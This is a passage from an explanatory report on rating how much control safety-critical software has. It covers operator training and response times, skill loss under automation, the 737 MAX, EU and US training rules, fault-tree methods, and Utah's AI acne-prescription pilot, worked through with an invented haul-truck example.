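The pilots with varied practice were no faster at naming the engine failure, but they handled the airplane better. Too much power from the good engine would roll the airplane at low speed. Three pilots from the other group added power as they lost control, which made things worse. A test that measured only response time would have shown almost no benefit from the training.

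The groups were small, and the test came soon after the practice, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. The benefit did not extend to a failure unrelated to the practice. When the airspeed indicator gradually became inaccurate, both groups took about two minutes to identify the problem, with no significant difference.

This result supports the argument by Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, that trainers can't prepare people directly for a threat nobody has identified. Some trainers instead teach a general routine in which a startled pilot relaxes, says aloud what is happening and then questions the evidence. Nineteen pilots who learned such a routine managed unexpected events better in an evaluation and said they planned to use it. At follow-up, only a small percentage had used it during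 an unexpected event in real operations. The pilots had trained only briefly, and their colleagues often did not know the routine.

Practice can also teach the wrong timing. To let pilots feel a stall develop, an instructor may ask them to wait after the stall alarm before recovering. *Negative transfer of training*, a study of 40 airline pilots, describes some experts' concern that this teaches pilots to suppress their response to the alarm.

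Drivers also benefit from practice. In a 2018 study of 60 people, Daniele Sportillo and colleagues found that those who had practiced taking over in a simulator or virtual reality reacted faster in a later test drive than those who had studied a user manual. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that drivers took over faster the second time. In both cases, though, the drivers knew that a take-over request was likely.

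Training may help drivers more when it teaches them where to look. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) found in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* that driving researchers had focused on teaching people to anticipate hazards. One such program used a short computer lesson to show places where a pedestrian or car might be hidden. Dennis Thomas and colleagues tested it on 5,251 newly licensed teenagers in California and reported in 2016 that young men who took the lesson had a 23 percent lower crash rate over the next year. Young women showed no benefit, and nobody has convincingly explained the difference. The study is unusual because it counted crashes, while most training studies measure only performance in a simulator.

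### Skills that fade

Operators lose some skills faster than others. In a 1971 study, Robert Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye control was still good, but their memory for procedures was much worse.

Automation can have a similar effect on people who work every day. In a 2014 study, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. Only two said they at least sometimes practiced with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells them how to steer. The pilots still flew well by hand, straying from just one of 48 assigned courses during arrivals. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and spotting failed instruments after the experimenters secretly disabled the warnings. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the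 automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

As operators forget their training, they keep the ability to move the controls but lose some of the ability to recognize a failure and choose what to do. This is a problem for functions that depend on a quick response, because recognizing the failure and choosing a response already take longer than moving the controls.

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies of skill loss. After more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than right after training. Few of those studies involved emergencies, so the figure is a poor guide to any particular job, but it suggests that a single course at the start of a career is not enough.

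A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of skill loss among experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4 percent afterward. The patients or the workload could also have changed, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. If AI did cause it, a clinic could not assume that its doctors would perform as well as before when the software failed.

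If each of the haul truck's operators heard a real edge alarm once in two years, they would have to maintain their skills almost entirely through drills. The mine could also use unannounced drills to measure response times, which would give it better evidence than a training certificate.

### Who has to be trained

Legal training duties vary widely, and they don't follow how quickly the operator must act.

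| Operator | Required training |
|---|---|
| US airline captain | Recurrent training, with a check or simulator session about every six months under the standard rules |
| US reactor operator | Continuing requalification, with an operating test every year |
| Operator of a US autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon | Training in what the system can and cannot do under realistic conditions |
| Person overseeing high-risk AI in the EU | The "necessary competence, training and authority" |
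| Driver of a partly automated car | Usually nothing beyond an ordinary driver's license |

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, makes the military services responsible for training and requires them to review it periodically. Operators and commanders both need the training, since commanders decide where and when to use the weapon. The directive sets no number of hours and no standard test, so a service can suit the training to the weapon, but it can also meet the requirement with training that is too predictable. The Patriot crews were trained, but their training routines encouraged them to trust the system.

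Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires deployers, the organizations that use high-risk AI systems, to assign oversight to people with suitable training and give them the authority to act. This would apply, for example, to a water company using AI as a safety component in its supply network. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as the water network, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The act does not cover military systems, and cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own safety laws.

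Among operators, car drivers often have the least time to act and the least training. A reactor crew may have most of an hour to act, while a driver using cruise control may have under three seconds. An airline can ground a pilot who fails a check, but a carmaker has no such control over its customers or the people who borrow their cars. Many drivers also misunderstand what their cars can do. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 53 percent of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise and 42 percent of regular users of Tesla's Autopilot said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, although neither system was designed for that.

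A carmaker can therefore rely only on what an ordinary licensed driver will do. If a function is safe only when the driver has practiced a special response, the carmaker has to change the function or keep untrained drivers from using it.

### Does training excuse poor design?

Critics of relying on training argue that it lets a manufacturer leave a hazard in place and blame the operator afterward. The Boeing 737 MAX is a strong example. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and few pilots could have been better prepared. This weakens the argument, made in 2019 by Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

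The airplane already had a second sensor, and comparing the two would have been the better remedy because it would have exposed the faulty one and protected every passenger, whoever was flying. The NTSB notes that experts generally agree aircraft should be designed to limit the consequences of human error, and a design that needs a perfect response within four seconds does the opposite.

Boeing, though, avoided both a safer design and extra training. It had agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a financial reason to insist that existing training was enough. Training operators can be expensive, which tempts manufacturers to assume that they are already trained. Requiring manufacturers to show that ordinary crews respond as assumed would remove much of that temptation.

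The critics' argument is weaker for hazards that engineers can't design away. No practical airliner can avoid every flock of birds, and the crew that landed on the Hudson River had no engine power when they had to choose between two airports and the water. Automatic protections also create new hazards, such as unneeded braking in cars. MCAS, which Boeing added to make the 737 MAX handle more safely, created one too. When a crew switches off a faulty system, a pilot still has to fly the airplane without it.

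The department's order of remedies reserves training for hazards that remain after engineers have made the improvements they reasonably can. Relying on training in the MAX did not follow that order, because engineers could have designed the aircraft to compare its sensors. Training is justified for landing without engines, since no reliable automatic system exists to replace the crew's judgment about where to land.

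### No extra time and no missing signs

Even excellent training helps little if the operator has too little time to respond. On the narrow road, where the haul truck's operator has 1.5 seconds, both improvements from training would cut late responses only from 72 to 57 percent. Narrowing the spread of response times alone would raise the figure to 79 percent, because the typical operator takes longer than 1.5 seconds and fewer responses would be unusually quick. Driving at half speed would reduce late responses far more than training would.

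Training also can't alert an operator to a failure that gives no sign. In a 2015 experiment described by Cardosi and colleagues, an autopilot stopped a descent to keep the airplane from going too fast. Nine of 16 pilots did not understand why. The other seven worked it out and reduced speed in 18 seconds on average. When the researchers added a cue that revealed the conflict between the pilot's settings and the automation, every pilot responded correctly, and faster. The machine already had the missing information, and a better display supplied it without extra training.

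Telling people to watch more carefully is no substitute for training. Mumaw and colleagues conclude that nobody can stay fully aware throughout a shift, and that urging pilots to remain vigilant will not work. Explaining the machine's limits is not always enough either. In the test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues, some drivers hit the obstacle even though they had received explicit instructions about what the car could not do.

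Training alone would not help a haul truck operator whose screen wrongly shows the truck in the middle of the road. The mine would have to install a separate radar before it could usefully train anyone to respond.

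## Rating a function when the assumptions are checked

Even if the mine installs the radar and trains its operators, someone must still decide whether the truck's steering software belongs in category 1 or category 2. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities call an accurate choice of category "imperative". They tell teams to consider complexity, autonomy and command authority, but give no procedure for doing so. Two assessors using the same definitions could therefore disagree. One could choose category 2 because the operator has 3.5 seconds to respond, and the other category 1 because one response in eight comes too late.

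Tran, Tran and Tran (2022) offer a procedure in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*. They had searched two computing databases and found almost nothing on the subject from the previous ten years.

### Starting from autonomous

Under their method, a team assumes that software has full control until the design shows otherwise. The team breaks each function into smaller ones until every piece belongs to software, hardware or a person. It rates the pieces from the top down, then works back up to see whether the ratings of the parts justify changing the rating of the whole. Six rules guide the work:

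1. A function starts in category 1.
2. It moves to a less autonomous category only if its structure fits that category's description.
3. A part takes the rating of the function it belongs to, unless the team knows a reason to change it.
4. Parts in different physical components can have different ratings.
5. A part that several functions share takes the most autonomous of its ratings.
6. A function may move to a less autonomous category if all its parts have done so.

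Tran and colleagues try this on three braking functions in a car:

| Function | What the software does | What protects people if it fails | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic slowing in cruise control | Slows the car to match the vehicle ahead | The driver, who must always watch that vehicle and can brake | 2 |
| Emergency braking | Brakes at full force if a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked | Nothing | 1 |
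| Brake assist | Adds full force when the driver hits the pedal hard | The driver is already braking, and the software cannot start without that | 3 |

The driver is the same in all three cases. The cruise control is designed for a driver who is watching the road, so the driver can brake if it fails. Emergency braking acts when the driver has not braked, too late for anyone to compensate if it fails.

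Within the cruise control, the radar that tracks the vehicle ahead qualifies for category 3 because it has redundant parts. The program that calculates the car's own speed stays in category 2 because there is only one such program, even though it uses several sensors. The software that controls the brakes and engine also stays in category 2. Its failure would disable the automatic slowing, which might be a reason to choose category 1, but the driver could still slow the car with the hydraulic brakes.

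The example is less convincing where the functions share software. All three use a program that applies the brakes, and Tran and colleagues leave it in category 2, though under their own rules it seems to belong in category 1. By the time the emergency braking uses this program, the driver has already failed to brake, so nobody can compensate if the program fails too. The program should therefore have the same category 1 rating as the emergency braking, and keep it wherever else the car uses the program.

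Rating brake assist as Category 3 also needs a condition. The software uses a pedal sensor to detect that the driver wants to brake. If it misreads a light touch as a hard stamp, it brakes at full force without the driver's agreement, and the car behind may hit it. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities tell teams to consider four kinds of failure: a function that does not happen, goes wrong, happens out of sequence or happens at the wrong time. If brake assist does not activate, the driver still has ordinary brakes, but preventing it from activating at the wrong time requires a second, independent check on the pedal.

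### Whether an inattentive driver still counts

Tran and colleagues list six ways in which redundant controllers must be independent. They apply all six to category 3, but for category 2 they require only an independent outside actor who can step in without relying on the failed software. Applying all six to a driver is therefore stricter than their method, but it shows what changes when the driver is inattentive.

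| Independence criterion | Driver watching the road | Driver who leaves it to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Gets data from a different source | Yes, from the driver's own eyes | No, if the driver looks only at the dashboard |
| Decides independently | Yes | No, the driver expects the car to brake |
| Acts independently | Yes, through the hydraulic brakes | Yes, if the driver presses the pedal |
| Was built independently | Yes | Yes |
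| Operates independently | Yes | Only after something prompts the driver |
| Fails independently | Mostly | No, the driver stopped watching because the car rarely fails |

The brakes are as good as before, but the driver no longer provides a separate judgment about when to use them.

The Department of Defense's definition of category 2 calls for "predetermined safe detection" as well as time to intervene, and someone has to do the detecting. A manufacturer could argue that a design qualifies if it allows enough time, even if the driver wastes it, but that argument fits only the part of the definition about time. In the earlier cruise-control example, the driver uses up the whole margin by looking at the center screen for more than 0.7 seconds after the first sign of trouble. The Ford driver in San Antonio looked at his screen for 1.0 to 1.6 seconds at a time.

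One driver's lapse doesn't invalidate the rating, just as one broken part doesn't prove that a brake design is bad. But a lapse that the manufacturer has good reason to expect can invalidate it. Tran and colleagues' category 2 rating depends on drivers watching the vehicle ahead. Given the research on attention, a company can't assume that drivers of a reliable hands-free car will always do so. Unless the company can show that its attention monitor gets drivers looking and braking in time, category 1 is the better rating.

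The car's software would stay at index 1, but the team could no longer lower the estimated chance of a collision by assuming the driver will catch the failure.

### A fault tree with the software already broken

Some teams want a number to check the category against. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, gets one from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a mishap back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If all the failures in a combination must occur to cause the mishap, and they are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

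Smith sets the chance that the software fails to 1. This follows the Department of Defense's 2010 handbook, which recommends that value for software without evidence to support a lower one. He assumes that an operator errs one time in 1,000 and a hardware device fails one time in 10,000. The result is the chance of a mishap once the software has failed:

- Software with nothing behind it: 1
- A warning display and an operator: 1 × 0.001 = 0.001
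- Controlling software and two safety devices: 1 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or one in 100 million

From such examples he derives these ranges:

| Chance of a mishap once the software has failed | Likely category |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 | 1 or 2; needs further analysis |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 in a trillion to 1 in 100 million | 3 |

Categories 4 and 5 have no range because their software cannot cause the mishap.

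An operator who errs one time in 10 gives a very different result from one who errs one time in 1,000, unless a device also protects the machine:

| Protection besides the software | Operator errs 1 time in 1,000 | Operator errs 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0.001, at the edge of category 2 | 0.1, category 1 or 2 |
| Operator and one device | 1 in 10 million, category 2 | 1 in 100,000, category 2 |
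| Operator and two devices | 1 in 100 billion, category 3 | 1 in a billion, category 3 |

When a design relies on the operator alone, its rating depends on how often the operator makes errors, which few teams can measure. Adding one independent device keeps the design in category 2 even if the estimate of operator error was too low by a factor of 100.

The haul truck has only its operator. Using the late-response rates calculated earlier, it comes out like this:

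| Truck and assumption | Chance of failure | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 13% | 1 or 2 |
| Half speed | 0.09% | 2 |
| Half speed, with a curve that has more very slow responses | 0.38% | 1 or 2 |
| Half speed, if the operator also picks the wrong truck one time in 100 | 1.1% | 1 or 2 |

At half speed, the truck qualifies for category 2 by 0.01 percentage points. It no longer qualifies if the calculation uses a different curve or allows for an occasional slip, even though the truck is the same.

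Smith calls the ranges a "rule of thumb", and an assessor shouldn't treat them as more than that. The limit of 0.001 is the operator error rate he assumed at the start, so if he had assumed 0.01, the limit would have been 0.01. MIL-STD-882E contains no such limits. The ranges also meet at one in 100 million. His category 2 design with two devices and one of his category 3 designs both give that result, so an assessor can't tell the two categories apart by that number alone.

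Under his model, the haul truck rates less favorably than the table suggests. When software controls hardware, as the truck's steering program does, he counts two safety devices and no operator. He counts an operator's response only when software displays a warning. A mine using his model would therefore need safety devices to put the steering in category 2.

Smith tested the ranges on one fictitious launching system, in which the mishap was an accidental launch. If the software was certain to fail, the chance of a launch was about one in a million, which indicates category 2. When he assumed that the software failed one time in 10, the chance fell to about four in a trillion, which indicates category 3. Making the software ten times less likely to fail reduced the chance of a launch more than 250,000-fold, presumably because the tree multiplied the probabilities of several software failures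 as if they were independent. He also left out software safeguards.

The fault tree is more useful for finding gaps than for setting a category. Fault-tree programs can list every combination of failures that leads to the mishap, and Smith advises teams to study this list before trying to move software out of category 1. If a combination contains only software failures, nothing outside the software protects against it, so the team knows where to add a device or a person's approval, even if it distrusts every probability in the tree.

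### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A physician who checks an AI's prescriptions may have days to review each one, but can still catch an error too late. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that Utah had authorized software from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the software produces a treatment plan. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's plan for three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case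 that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a clinician.

MIL-STD-882E does not govern the pilot, so the categories below are an analysis, not an official rating. The two harms are invented. In both, the patient starts using a cream two days after the software prescribes it. One has a severe allergic reaction on first use, and the other develops a burn after ten days of use.

| Stage | Can a physician prevent the reaction on day 2? | Can a physician prevent the burn on day 12? |
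|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Yes: category 3 | Yes: category 3 |
| Review within a week | Only if the review comes in the first two days: category 1 | Yes, if the patient gets the message in time: category 2 |
| Monthly 10 percent sample | Almost never: category 1 | Rarely: category 1 |

If the monthly review happens on a single day, a prescription has about a 1 in 25 chance of being reviewed before day 12. The review can still protect later patients by revealing a pattern of mistakes. But if 10 of 500 prescriptions were wrong, a random sample of 50 would miss all 10 about a third of the time.

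The rating for the first stage depends on how independent the two physicians are. If both rely on the same photographs and questionnaire, neither will know about an allergy the patient forgot to mention, even if they judge separately. Category 3 is therefore reasonable for a bad choice of drug but doubtful for a mistake in the patient's answers.

Patients can also intervene. They can message a physician at any time, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes weekly check-ins. If the company tells patients in advance to stop using a cream that burns, stopping is a planned response, and burns that develop slowly could qualify for category 2 even in the last stage. But patients have no training and may think that burning means the cream is working.

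The severity of the harm matters as much as the timing. If the worst outcome were an injury that kept a patient off work for a day, moving from category 3 to category 1 would change the software's index from 4 to 3, and the developer would have to test the software and analyze its requirements and architecture. If a patient could die, the same move would change the index from 2 to 1, and the developer would also have to analyze the code. The company's chief medical adviser told KSL that human clinicians handle any medication that isn't applied to the skin. In the later stages, when physicians can rarely step in early enough, this limit probably protects patients more than the reviews do.

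To reach the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Even if none of 100 patients has a serious event, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If physicians disagreed with 5 percent of prescriptions during the second stage, up to 25 prescriptions they would not have written would have gone out before anyone reviewed them. Some of those disagreements might be differences in preference, since two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams.

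Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state's AI office posted on November 24, 2026, which would define "meaningful review" of an AI system's output. The review would have to take place before the output reaches the patient. Checking a sample or reviewing cases afterward would not count, nor would a review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under a special agreement with the state, which Nolla already has.

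The draft also excludes any arrangement in which the output goes ahead unless a clinician stops it. MIL-STD-882E is more permissive, because a person with a veto and enough time to use it can justify category 2. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, put the main boundary of their five-level scale in nearly the same place as Utah, between software that needs a person's informed authorization for each case and software that acts without it. Nolla's software would cross that boundary at the start of the second stage, even though a physician still reviews every case.

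### When an assumption fails

If the mine learns that 13 percent of responses come too late, it can rate the steering software as autonomous, slow the truck, add an automatic stop or restrict where the truck drives. It can also combine these.

Changing the rating is the quickest choice but improves safety the least. The truck's software is already at index 1, so the new rating would require no additional tests. The mine would stop claiming the operator as protection, which would make its risk estimate more accurate and may force it to choose another remedy. For the loading arm, where the worst mishap is a crushed hand, the new rating would add a requirement for code analysis.

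Slowing the truck works if the operator gets a clear sign but has too little time to respond. At 6.7 meters per second, about two-thirds of full speed, the operator has 6.5 seconds and about 1 percent of responses come too late, so the mine need not halve the speed. Each trip takes 50 percent longer than at full speed. Reducing late responses to 0.1 percent would mean slowing to about 5 meters per second, so each further gain in safety reduces production further.

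An automatic stop works even if the operator never looks up. Suppose a separate computer uses the edge radar and applies the brakes when the truck is 1.5 meters from the drop. The truck drifts another meter while braking from full speed, so it stops half a meter from the edge. The steering software could then qualify for category 2 by relying on the automatic stop instead of the operator.

But the new braking computer needs its own rating. Like emergency braking in a car, it acts when nobody has intervened, so its software belongs in category 1. The mine still has to do the hardest assurance work, but on a small braking program instead of a large steering one, which makes the analysis and testing easier.

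This remedy also needs a state that is actually safe. A haul truck can usually stop, but an airliner can't, and a car that stops in a highway lane may cause a different crash. Prescribing software has a simple safe state, since it can withhold the prescription and send the patient to a physician. Liu and Liu propose that a system withhold an action, work with less authority or suspend itself when the conditions that justified its authority no longer hold.

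Restricting use makes sense when an assumption holds only under some conditions. The mine could keep automated trucks off narrow roads and stop them in the rain. Utah has another prescribing pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending it. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that as of November the pilot was still in its initial phase, with a practitioner authorizing every request. Keeping it in that phase ensures that a practitioner checks each renewal first, but limits how much of the practitioners' time the software can save.

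A restriction is stronger if the machine enforces it. If a truck automatically stays off a narrow road, the restriction doesn't depend on a dispatcher remembering it.

The choice should follow from which assumption failed. Slowing the truck, for instance, gives the operator no help if the alarm never sounds.

### Changes that reopen a rating

A correct rating can become wrong without anyone touching the software it describes. The mine's slow truck barely qualified for category 2 under Smith's rule of thumb. Each change below is enough to end that, using the same lateness formula and invented inputs:

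| Change at half speed | Effect on the operator | Late responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 s available, typical response 2 s | 0.09% |
| An update delays the alarm by 1 second to reduce false alarms | 8.5 s available | 0.19% |
| The mine raises the speed from 5 to 6 m/s | 7.5 s available | 0.41% |
| The mine hires new operators | Typical response 3 s | 1.1% |
| The trucks move to a road with 1 meter less room | 5.5 s available | 2.2% |
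| The mine gives each operator more trucks | Busy with another truck 5% of the time, and misses the alarm | 5% |

The largest effect comes from a staffing decision that a software team might never hear about. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities therefore tell teams to assess operational impacts as well as proposed changes to the system. The team looks for effects on known hazards, then for new hazards, and reduces any added risk. It also updates the affected records, which can include hazard analyses, fault trees and safety requirements.

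Other events should reopen a rating even if no formula captures them:

- Someone removes or disables a safeguard, as Uber did with Volvo's automatic braking.
- Engineers connect the machine to a larger system, so that a backup no longer covers every failure.
- A drill, a near miss or an accident reveals that operators respond more slowly than the rating assumed.
- The software becomes so reliable that operators rarely see it fail and stop watching.

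The last of these is easy to miss because it looks like an improvement. If a mine's trucks used to drift once a week and now drift once a year, the mine can no longer use its operators' old response times to justify category 2.

Retraining can change what a perception system has learned from data to recognize without changing the program around it, so a team that reviews only changed code could miss the difference. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes work at a US Army safety office to adapt several of its criteria to AI, including those for the software's control authority and for software changes.

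Mutuel also recommends system-theoretic process analysis, partly because it can find hazards that involve no failure. Analysts ask whether each command would be dangerous if it were missing, given in the wrong situation, mistimed, too long, or too short. Suppose the mine moves its trucks to a road with crumbling edges. The steering software keeps them 1 meter from the drop, as designed, and the ground gives way. A team that considered only software failures would have no reason to revisit the rating.

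The Utah pilot formally controls some changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the safety protocol in its proposal and requires all parties to sign any amendment. The agreement lasts 12 months and is not an endorsement. A time limit is useful because someone has to review the arrangement even if nobody has reported a change.

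### Whether to count people at all

Some engineers would never count a person as protection when they rate software. An operator who passes a test in the morning may be tired by the afternoon, and nobody can inspect attention as they would a brake. Operators are also more likely to stop watching software when it is reliable, and a company that relies on operators can blame them after an accident.

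The strongest reason for counting people is that they can recognize dangers the designers didn't foresee. A haul truck operator may notice smoke or a stranger on the road even when no sensor is designed to detect either. People also don't share the software's coding errors. The Lion Air crew that landed safely the day before the first 737 MAX crash worked out how to handle a failure that Boeing had not described to them.

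If a machine gets the same rating with or without a stop button and an attentive operator, the rating gives the manufacturer no reason to pay for the button, an alarm or operator training. A regulator could require those things directly, but would have to know in advance what every machine needs.

A fair compromise is for the assessor to treat people as Smith treats software, setting their chance of failure to 1 and lowering it only given evidence. Correct, timely responses to 30 surprise alarms would roughly support a failure rate of one in 10, if the trials were independent and resembled real emergencies. Supporting a rate of one in 1,000 would take 3,000 alarms, more than most mines could run.

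Under that rule, operators would often earn some credit in the risk estimate, but they would seldom be enough by themselves to put controlling software in category 2. This seems right because wrongly giving credit is the more dangerous mistake. If the loading arm's assessor makes it, the team skips the analysis of software that could crush someone's hand before anyone can stop it, whereas wrongly denying credit only leads the team to analyze code it could have skipped.
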